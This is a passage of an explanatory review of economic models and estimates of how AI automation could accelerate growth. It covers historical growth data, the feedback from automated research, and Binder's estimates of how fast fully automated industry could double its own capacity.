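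The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show an acceleration. He still finds continuous acceleration more plausible than three separate exponentials, because it is simpler and fits the better data since 1500, when growth rose over several centuries rather than in one jump. Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fit his own data better, with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so the sum should fit better even if it is wrong.

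Holden Karnofsky had relied on the idea that growth accelerates in his writing about AI. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), he writes that he still considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

Knowing which of the two readings is right would not settle what happens next. If growth sped up through a series of separate changes, more may follow, and Roodman notes that output would also reach infinity in finite time if Hanson's series of modes continued long enough. In Garfinkel's view, the industrial revolution may have been the last such change. Hanson's estimate of about two weeks looks precise because his three ratios happen to be similar, but only two come from economic history.

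Even perfect data on two accelerations would be a poor guide to the date of a third. If accelerations come at a steady rate per year, two in 12,000 years imply a chance of less than 2 percent of another in the next hundred. The chance is above 40 percent if they instead come at a steady rate per doubling of output, because output doubled only about 15 times over those 12,000 years and, at today's pace, will double about four more times in the next hundred. The record is too short to show which way of counting is better.

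We can be much surer that growth rates have changed by large factors. Before 1500, population, and output with it, took more than a thousand years to double, while output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. No plausible error in the ancient figures could account for a difference that large. So it is a mistake to rule out much faster growth on the grounds that growth rates never change much. But we can't work out from history alone when the next change will come or how fast growth would then be. Forecasting either requires some account of what would cause the change.

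## How automation could speed up growth

In standard growth theory, the workforce limits how fast an economy can grow, because people can turn part of each year's output into more machines but not into more workers. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that machines able to do the workers' jobs would remove this limit. He calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, and labour was too when more food led to more people. Labour would become accumulable again if money could buy machines that replace workers.

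### Diminishing returns to capital

Suppose that technology and the number of workers stay fixed. The first computer in an office raises output a lot, but a fifth computer for the same clerk adds almost nothing. A common formula for this is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is about one third. Doubling capital then raises output by only 26 percent.

Wear and tear, however, doubles when capital doubles. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because replacing what wears out then takes all the savings. Doubling the savings rate to 40 percent would eventually raise output by 41 percent, but then growth would stop again. In this theory, output per worker can keep growing only if technology keeps improving.

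### When capital does the work

Now suppose that machines can do every task, including building more machines. Twice as much capital then produces twice as much output, so

Y = A × K

where A is output per unit of capital per year. If capital is worth three years of output, A is one third. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If s is the savings rate and d the share of capital that wears out each year, people add sAK of new capital and lose dK of old capital. Dividing by K gives the continuous growth rate:

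g = sA − d

If capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, the economy grows 1.7 percent a year with a savings rate of 20 percent and almost 12 percent a year with a savings rate of 50 percent. The table shows growth rates and doubling times for other combinations, all with the same rate of wear.

| Savings rate | Capital worth 3 years of output | Capital worth 1 year of output | Capital worth 6 months of output |
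|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% (42 years) | 15% (4.6 years) | 35% (2 years) |
| 50% | 12% (5.9 years) | 45% (18 months) | 95% (9 months) |
| 80% | 22% (3.2 years) | 75% (11 months) | 155% (5 months) |

The top left figure is lower than the world's present growth rate. Automation still raises growth, because an economy with a fixed workforce and no better technology would stop growing. But replacing workers with machines is not enough for fast growth if people save no more and capital is no more productive than before.

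The larger change is that saving more and improving technology can both raise the growth rate itself. In the automated economy, doubling the savings rate from 20 to 40 percent raises growth from 1.7 to 8.3 percent a year for as long as people keep saving that much. Better technology also raises the growth rate, because it raises A. If A improves by 2 percent a year and people save 20 percent, growth reaches 8.3 percent after 35 years and almost 22 percent after 70. Growth keeps accelerating in this case, but it would take a long time to become explosive.

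An economy that saves 80 percent of its output can double every year only if its capital is worth no more than about one year of output. Doubling every six months would require capital worth less than seven months of output. If capital were worth three years of output, the economy could double only every 2.4 years, even if nobody consumed anything. Doubling in months therefore requires capital that can replace itself in months. How close real factories could come to that is an empirical question.

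Trammell and Korinek add that capital can grow this way even if machines replace workers only in the industries that make capital goods. Other industries would still need people, so consumption would grow more slowly than capital. If capital grew by 30 percent a year and α in the consumer industries were one third, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year.

The second refinement is to include land and other natural resources, which machines can't make. Their share of income is below 5 percent. If it were 5 percent, full automation would raise long-run growth from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times, so progress of 1 percent a year would eventually give 20 percent growth. But an economy that starts with capital worth three years of output and saves 20 percent of its output would take about 80 years to reach even 8 percent growth.

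### The price of a digital worker

Automation might also make capital much more productive if the machines that replace workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate the cost of such machines from computing prices. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. AI hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000, so a digital worker would cost about that much if AI software were as efficient as the brain.

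In the model, investment buys both digital workers and ordinary capital, and technology doesn't improve. If each digital worker costs $15,000, growth is about 1.5 times the savings rate, so a 20 percent savings rate gives 30 percent growth. At $150,000 per worker, the same savings rate gives only 6 percent. Both growth figures leave out wear and tear. If capital lost 5 percent of its value a year, growth would be 5 percentage points lower.

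Growth is so fast partly because of the price and partly because digital workers in the model need little other equipment. When investment is divided to maximize growth, each digital worker has only about $6,400 of other equipment, while the United States has about $420,000 of capital per worker. The model assumes that a worker with so little equipment still produces more than a quarter as much as a worker does now. That may be reasonable for accounting or programming, but a digital truck driver still needs a truck. If every digital worker needed as much equipment as US workers have today, growth at a 20 percent savings rate would fall back to around 2 percent.

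Businesses could profit from replacing workers even if the machines cost far more. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, where capital earns a third of income, robots are worth building once they cost less than twice the capital that each worker uses. At the US level of capital per worker, a machine that could do everything a typical worker does, and lasted as long as other capital, would be worth building at up to about $850,000. This limit rises as wages rise. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would eventually come even without a sudden fall in the cost of machines, as long as such machines are possible.

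### Automated research

Research needs labour too, so machines that could do it might speed up technological progress. Growth economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

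Under this equation, steady progress requires ever more research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the US economy as a whole. At that ratio, research effort has to grow eightfold each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long.

If machines do the research, higher output can pay for more of it. Suppose that output is A × K^α, and that capital and research effort both grow in line with output. Capital is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and putting this into Jones's equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to

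A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

The growth rate rises as technology improves if the exponent is positive, which is the case when

α + λ/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition. They use 0.32 for λ/β, so growth accelerates if α is above 0.68, which means that doubling capital raises output by at least 60 percent. With full automation, α would be close to 1. Even if natural resources had a 5 percent share, α would be well above 0.68.

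This condition is much harder to meet if machines do all the research but production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek show that λ/β must then be above 1, three times the estimate for the whole economy. Progress could still be fast for a while as spending on automated research rose rapidly. They calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, if the software were as capable and efficient as the brain. But in the long run growth would again depend on population, and more strongly than before.

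The condition also doesn't show how quickly growth would accelerate. Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of λ to β, but the speed depends on λ itself. Doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 7 percent if λ is 0.1.

### Research on chips and software

The ratio varies widely between industries. Trammell and Korinek report that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests a ratio of about 5. For AI software, they put it above 1. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the industry's own researchers made all the progress, though some of it may have come from elsewhere.

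Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips.

These high returns are the main reason *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets explosive growth from so little automation. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research in every sector. If machines automate the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13 percent. A simpler calculation, with only one kind of research and the economy-wide ratio of one third, puts the threshold at about two thirds.

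Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Automating 8 percent of all tasks would double the long-run growth rate. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

Both the 13 percent threshold and the six-year result depend on the assumption that tasks only people can do never slow down the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still explode if machines keep taking over new tasks fast enough.

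In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model of AI research with bottlenecks of this kind to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly and to do more work with the same computing power. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the 1 that acceleration requires, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. AI progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

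Other doubts concern the ideas equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it takes time to build a better AI system and put it to work on the next one. If that time can't shrink toward zero, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

Trammell and Korinek describe models in which some experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a limit. Competition could also slow research. A company profits from an invention only until somebody makes a better one, so very fast progress might leave too little time to recover the cost of developing it. Research may also need information from people using new products in the real world, which virtual researchers could not produce by themselves, however many there were.

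### Growth before full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which growth can speed up long before machines do every task. Investment in chips and AI research allows machines to take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more investment. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in the model, which creates bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

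How much automation speeds up growth depends on how quickly it happens. With the default settings, even unlimited machine labour on 30 percent of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input only about 2.5-fold, assuming that all the displaced workers move to other tasks. If that gain came within a few years, growth would be very fast, but spread over 40 years it would add only about 2 percentage points a year to the growth of labour input. Growth would continue at the faster pace only if machines took over still more tasks.

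Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which workers can't change tasks, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The economy still grew 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

The default version's figure for AI investment has already proved far too high. It put the best level for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while actual spending is still below 1 percent of world output. The model also had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain the investment gap, but one reason is that a single planner who knows the future makes all the model's investment decisions. Adding the investor uncertainty and the research shortfall lowers AI investment only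 to about 15 percent of output.

Critics also note that GATE leaves out the time businesses need to adopt new technology and the robots that manual work requires. But the model also holds technology outside AI constant, so automated research can improve only chips and AI software. *GATE* acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low. If AI could improve all technology, the model's output would often go to infinity, which its method of choosing investments can't easily handle.

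### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson concluded in 2021 that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their work, lists as the strongest objections that governments might restrict AI, that automation might take a century or more, and that AI systems might be too hard to align with what their users want. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities.

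These odds are far higher than most economists would have given. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in world GDP per head would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey had no questions about explosive growth and no mention of AI, and Davidson's impression is that few of the experts specialized in such long-term forecasts.

Like Roodman, Davidson finds that growth models produce steady growth only under special conditions, so he sees little theoretical support for growth continuing at 2 percent. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that the theory behind Jones's equation explains recent steady growth. Under that theory, income growth will slow as population growth does, unless machines take over research and production. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

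So far, the economic data show no sign of a growth explosion. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek note that growth is not rising, that information technology's share of capital is not rising sharply, and that machines still mostly complement workers instead of replacing them. The supply chains for robots and computers show little sign of a takeoff either. Trammell and Korinek caution that if the acceleration began inside AI research, it might barely appear in economic data until shortly before growth took off.

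## How quickly automated factories could double their own capacity

Once machines do all the work, an economy can grow only as fast as its factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest continuous rate at which they could grow if all output went into new capital rather than consumption. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's production methods, or in four to eight months if engineers redesigned production for machines.

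### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and has one kind of machine that can do either job. In a year, a machine can make 100 tonnes of steel or assemble two new machines. Each new machine contains 50 tonnes of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, growth is fastest when 50 make steel and 50 assemble new machines. The first 50 make 5,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the other 50 assemble. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year and doubles about every nine months.

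Growth depends heavily on how machines are divided between steel and assembly. With 80 machines on steel and 20 on assembly, the economy would add only 40 machines a year before wear, and three quarters of the steel would go unused. After wear, growth would fall to 0.3 a year, so the economy would double every 2.3 years.

Growth also depends on how many hours the machines run. If they ran twice as long each week, 100 machines would make 200 new ones a year. Growth would rise to 1.9 a year if the machines wore out no faster, or to 1.8 if they wore out twice as fast.

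An economy with more industries has one equation like this for each product:

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + g × amount held as capital

The right-hand side adds up the needs of all industries, and g is the growth rate. For machines in the example, 100 = 10 + g × 100, so g is 0.9. Economists write all the equations together as

x = (A + D + gB)x

where x lists the output of every industry. A, D and B are tables of what each industry needs per unit of its own output: A for inputs, D for replacements and B for capital. A theorem about such tables guarantees that there is one largest g, and one mix of industries that achieves it.

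### What goes into Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solves this equation for 398 US industries. He takes A from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity needed for a dollar's worth of metal. He takes B and D from official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them. He sets household consumption and foreign trade to zero.

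Most plants stand idle for part of the week, so Binder uses a Census Bureau survey to estimate how much more they could make. At the survey's "emergency capacity", every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no stops. He expects robot-run factories to fall between the two.

Robots and computers replace workers. In the central case, a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work nearly all the time. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing power. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes 10^15 operations a second for a human brain, though plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. At his figure, one server provides enough computing power to replace about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data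 centre.

In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5 percent of output to almost 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. The economy also doesn't need to copy homes or restaurants. This helps explain why it can double in about a year. By comparison, an economy whose capital is worth three years of output would take 2.4 years to double, even if it consumed nothing.

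### Doubling times with today's methods

The table gives the continuous growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets. Each row adds one complication to the row above.

| Included in the calculation | Today's running hours | Emergency capacity | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
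| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

If none of the output is consumed, it doubles every 1.2 years at emergency capacity and every nine months with plants running nonstop. With plausible consumption, those doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

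For the last row, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The figures in the table match a ρ of 10 percent a year and an η of 1.5. Binder thinks people might save more than these values imply, because companies and countries that reinvested less would soon fall behind their rivals.

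*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay for general readers, gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is about right for the rates near the top of the emergency column, before accounting for delays and costlier mining. Halving the rate that includes them gives a doubling time of 28 months.

According to the essay, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not slow growth significantly. Binder's detailed results show a larger effect. At emergency capacity, that increase would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 11 to 18 months.

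The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 industrial countries, assuming free labour and today's running hours. He set aside Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. In the other 16, the doubling time ranged from about one year in Finland and France to 1.8 years in Germany. He could not find reliable figures for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because its industry uses more labour.

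### How delays slow growth

A two-year wait for a new factory matters little when the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If the economy doubles every ten months, the resources tied up in construction could have more than quadrupled elsewhere in that time.

Suppose each unit of capital makes new capital at a rate a, and the new capital enters service after a delay of L years. What enters service today was made L years ago, when the whole stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−rL). Leaving out wear, the growth rate r must satisfy

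r = a × exp(−rL)

If a is 1.5 a year and there is no delay, the economy doubles every 5.5 months. With a three-month delay, the growth rate r falls to 1.13 a year, the solution to r = 1.5 × exp(−0.25r), and the doubling time rises to 7.4 months. The table gives doubling times for other values of a and the delay.

| Growth rate without delay | No delay | 3-month delay | 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
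| 0.75 a year | 11.1 months | 13.0 months | 17.7 months |
| 1.5 a year | 5.5 months | 7.4 months | 11.5 months |
| 3 a year | 2.8 months | 4.4 months | 7.9 months |

A three-month delay lengthens the doubling time by 17 percent in the first row and 60 percent in the last. Better machines also help less when delays are long. With a one-year delay, doubling a from 1.5 to 3 cuts the doubling time by only about a third, instead of half.

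Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders use their materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average delay were two years for structures and zero for equipment, growth at emergency capacity would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, and the economy would still double in 17 months.

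### Redesigning production for machines

These results assume that machines replace workers but production methods stay the same. But companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder next considers four ways engineers could redesign production, using only technology that already exists or that industry used in the past, and asks how fast the economy could then grow.

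The first change is to stop providing for human workers. Factories would no longer need offices, car parks, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. Binder removes offices and most of the services that exist only for staff, and takes 10 percent off the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings that people now drive or work in. He is more confident in this change than in the other three.

The second is to run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the gap between plants to things AI could supply, such as good management and skilled staff, and assumes AI would close that part of the gap. This raises growth only modestly, partly because he assumes half of the improvement saves labour, which is already cheap.

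Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. Nearly all of the machine's work would come when it was a negligible part of the economy, so it would be better to build something cheaper that wears out sooner. It is hard to know how much cheaper, because a foundation still has to carry its load and a cable its current. Binder relied on the AI model Claude to judge how far each kind of capital could be slimmed down, and no measurements support the figures. About half of the estimated gain comes from industrial and commercial buildings.

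The last change is to use more labour and less equipment. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage, so a steelworks with fifty robot workers and simple machinery might be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of equipment. American industry used to be more labour-intensive. Binder calculates that the US self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with machines.

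He estimates the gain from this change in two ways. The first uses a standard formula for how companies swap labour for capital when the prices of labour and capital change. The second uses recorded production methods from the US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. A computer program chooses the combination of methods that gives the fastest growth, covering the 97 goods he could compare across the years. Each method comes with the other inputs of its time, so a 1972 metal smelter also has to use 1972 construction methods. Heavy industrial goods mostly come from the oldest tables.

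| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with the fastest construction | 0.68 a year | 12 months |
| The same, without provision for human workers | 0.88 a year | 9 months |
| All four changes, using the substitution formula | 1.28 to 1.41 a year | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without provision for human workers | 1.12 a year | 7 months |
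| Older methods for all 97 goods, with the other three changes | 1.69 to 1.84 a year | 4.5 to 5 months |

From these results, Binder estimates a self-reproduction rate of 1 to 2 a year, which gives his doubling time of four to eight months. These rates are for emergency capacity and account for delays, but not for consumption or costlier mining. Applying the earlier savings formula would lengthen the doubling time to between seven and fourteen months.

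### Other ways to estimate the speed

Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that a shortage of workers leaves most of that ability unused. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

A factory can seem to reproduce itself faster than it really does, because suppliers make much of what it needs. In the two-industry example, 50 assembly machines build 50 new ones in six months, but only because another 50 machines are making steel for them. The whole economy therefore grows about half as fast as the assembly shop could if its steel came from outside the economy. The gap is even wider in Binder's data. Machine-tool makers could replace the machine tools used throughout their own supply chain in about four weeks,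 and steelworks could replace the steel used throughout theirs in under three, but the whole economy takes seven months to double in the same calculation. Hanson's figure may be right for some factories, but it is probably too fast for an economy using current methods.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note they describe as rough. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Finally, very small machines assemble things at the scale of atoms, a technology that does not yet exist.

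The tenfold gain looks optimistic. It comes from multiplying three rough estimates: twofold for more productive workers, threefold for better-run organisations and twofold for office workers who move to manual jobs. The threefold figure is based on the gap between the best firms and the average, and on the assumption that AI could close nearly all of it. Binder's estimate for plants is far more cautious because he counts only a third of a smaller gap. Producing ten times as much would also take ten times as much material, and the extra workers would have to share today's equipment.

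For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number. They compare what factories produce with the capital they need, and separately work out how soon a robot pays for itself. In the main text they put the first doubling on the order of a year, but in the appendix they conclude that it would take a few years. Either would be a large change from the last doubling of industrial robots, which took six years.

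Some researchers expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three would take three years and the next three would take 18 months. After 18 doublings, in a little less than six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and the doubling time would be less than a week.

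Cheaper robots alone would not produce this acceleration. In Binder's results, making robots and computing free raises growth at emergency capacity only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year, because nearly all the investment goes into other things. Buildings, machine tools and power stations would also have to become cheaper at a similar pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of capital whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest. They base their lower limit of days or weeks on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but not that a system able to build power stations could.

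In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how soon existing industry could supply the robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace is a reliable guide to future growth, because production started near zero and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

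In one scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them is nearly unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Parts would also be scarce. A humanoid needs precision gears, called reducers, at its main joints, and the world currently makes enough of two types for only about 500,000 robots a year.

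Denain and Rivière think that production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, 10 million robots would replace 40 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the process Binder studies, in which robots build more robots. Their estimates are therefore a better guide to the first few years than to how fast an automated economy could eventually grow.

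### Weak points in the estimates

These fast doubling times all assume that machines can do the work. Binder grants that full automation may not happen, but calls that "a claim about technology rather than economics". In August 2026 he wrote that AI systems were still not close to doing everything people can do at a competitive cost. He thinks robots would follow soon after such systems arrived, because most of the machinery already exists. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have used other remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so robots mainly lack a capable controller.

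Full automation in this sense has to include construction, machining, assembly, repairs and whatever else keeps a plant running. If some of those tasks still needed people, the supply of workers could eventually limit growth again. The work of doctors and babysitters doesn't have to be automated, since factories can multiply without it.

A change in prices alone would not affect the result, even though the input-output tables are in dollars and factories need physical things. If the price of steel doubled, the steel industry's sales and its customers' steel bills would both double, and the same tonnage would still make the same number of machines. The method also has a good early record. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

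Averages are a bigger problem because a dollar spent on machinery might buy a simple pump or a rare precision tool, and Binder's figures count both as the same product. The data on each industry's capital use are coarser still, with only about 70 industry groups. When Binder compared two sets of US data, the one with 45 industries gave a growth rate about 11 percent lower than the one with 398, so coarse data do not always make growth look faster. But the comparison can't reveal scarce products that even the finer data group with common ones.

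The calculation leaves out trade, so it also assumes that the country could make the goods it imports with the same methods its own industries use. This assumption is most doubtful for goods that few countries know how to make, such as the most advanced chips.

The estimates for redesigned production extrapolate furthest from the data. Economists measure how companies substitute labour for equipment from fairly small changes in wages, and Binder applies their results to a fall in wages of more than 90 percent. Comparing goods across seventy years is also difficult. Steel and electricity have changed little enough to compare by the tonne or the kilowatt-hour, but for many kinds of machinery he has to use prices adjusted for inflation. The range of four to eight months is therefore much less certain than the one-year estimate for today's methods.

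Chip factories might take longer to multiply than Binder's averages imply, because they depend on specialized equipment with long lead times. He replies that chips would be a small part of the capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for the longer lead times. He says he has not studied the question in detail and may have missed a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

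Chips could be a bottleneck even if they are a small share of spending, just as the gears that now limit humanoid robots are a tiny part of world industry. It depends on whether spending ten times as much would produce ten times as many chips, and how soon, which the tables don't show. Manufacturers might also be able to use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make, if robots could run on them.

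Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but "say[s] very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because a self-reproduction rate is the highest growth rate that a set of production methods allows once the economy has the right mix of industries. Actual growth could be slower if owners chose to consume more, governments forbade the factories, or the economy took many years to reach that mix. However, Binder leaves out all new technology beyond what automation itself requires, and better methods would raise the limit.

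## The first doublings from today's economy and the physical limits

An economy can grow at its self-reproduction rate only when it mostly makes machines, metals and buildings. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so the first doubling after full automation would be the slowest. Later doublings could be much faster, but Earth can support only a limited number of them.

### Why the first doubling is slow

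Machinery and basic metals make up less than 2 percent of US output, compared with about 24 percent in the mix of output that grows fastest. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. Even with unlimited robot workers, such an economy would have few machine tools with which to make more.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first works out a simple case. Every year, investors put a share f of today's output into a fully automated sector. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, which by itself would give growth at a rate g. If each unit of yearly output takes k units of capital, the sector becomes as large as the whole of today's economy after

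T = ln(1 + g × k / f) / g

years, and total output has then doubled. Binder gets about five years when f is 13 percent, roughly the share of US output that now goes into buildings and equipment. When f is 0.1 percent, the doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years, because most of the sector's capital comes from its own growth.

His fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries. A planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and consumption can't fall below today's level. Robots replace workers, but production methods stay the same. The planner does best by first moving to the mix of industries that grows fastest, whatever goods people want in the end.

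Industries grow at different speeds, so there is no single date when "the economy" doubles. Binder measures doublings by the output of energy utilities, because every industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest of the key industries to expand. Machinery and metals can double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Power generation takes longer because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

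The table shows how long energy output takes to double when plants run at emergency capacity. The delay is the average time before new capital starts working.

| Share of output saved | Delay | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
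| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, so the second row is close to his central case. Running hours matter about as much as delays. With no delays and consumption fixed at today's level, the first doubling takes 2.4 years at emergency capacity and 4.3 years at today's hours.

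Saving more than about 70 percent of output hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the extra investment. Free robots and computing would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months at today's hours. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would bring it forward by a few months at most. They are worth about $50 trillion, but most are still in use, and much of the rest is housing, which is little help in building factories.

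The model leaves out some likely sources of delay. It assumes that automation already works everywhere and that a planner knows what to build, while real investors might hesitate and early robot builders would still be learning. On the other hand, capital-goods industries may have expanded substantially before full automation arrives. Binder mentions both possibilities but doesn't estimate their size. The model also can't show a shortage of machine tools in particular, because it has only 71 broad industries. Binder does expect investors to bid against one another for these tools and push up the prices of physical goods at first.

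### A test for gradual change

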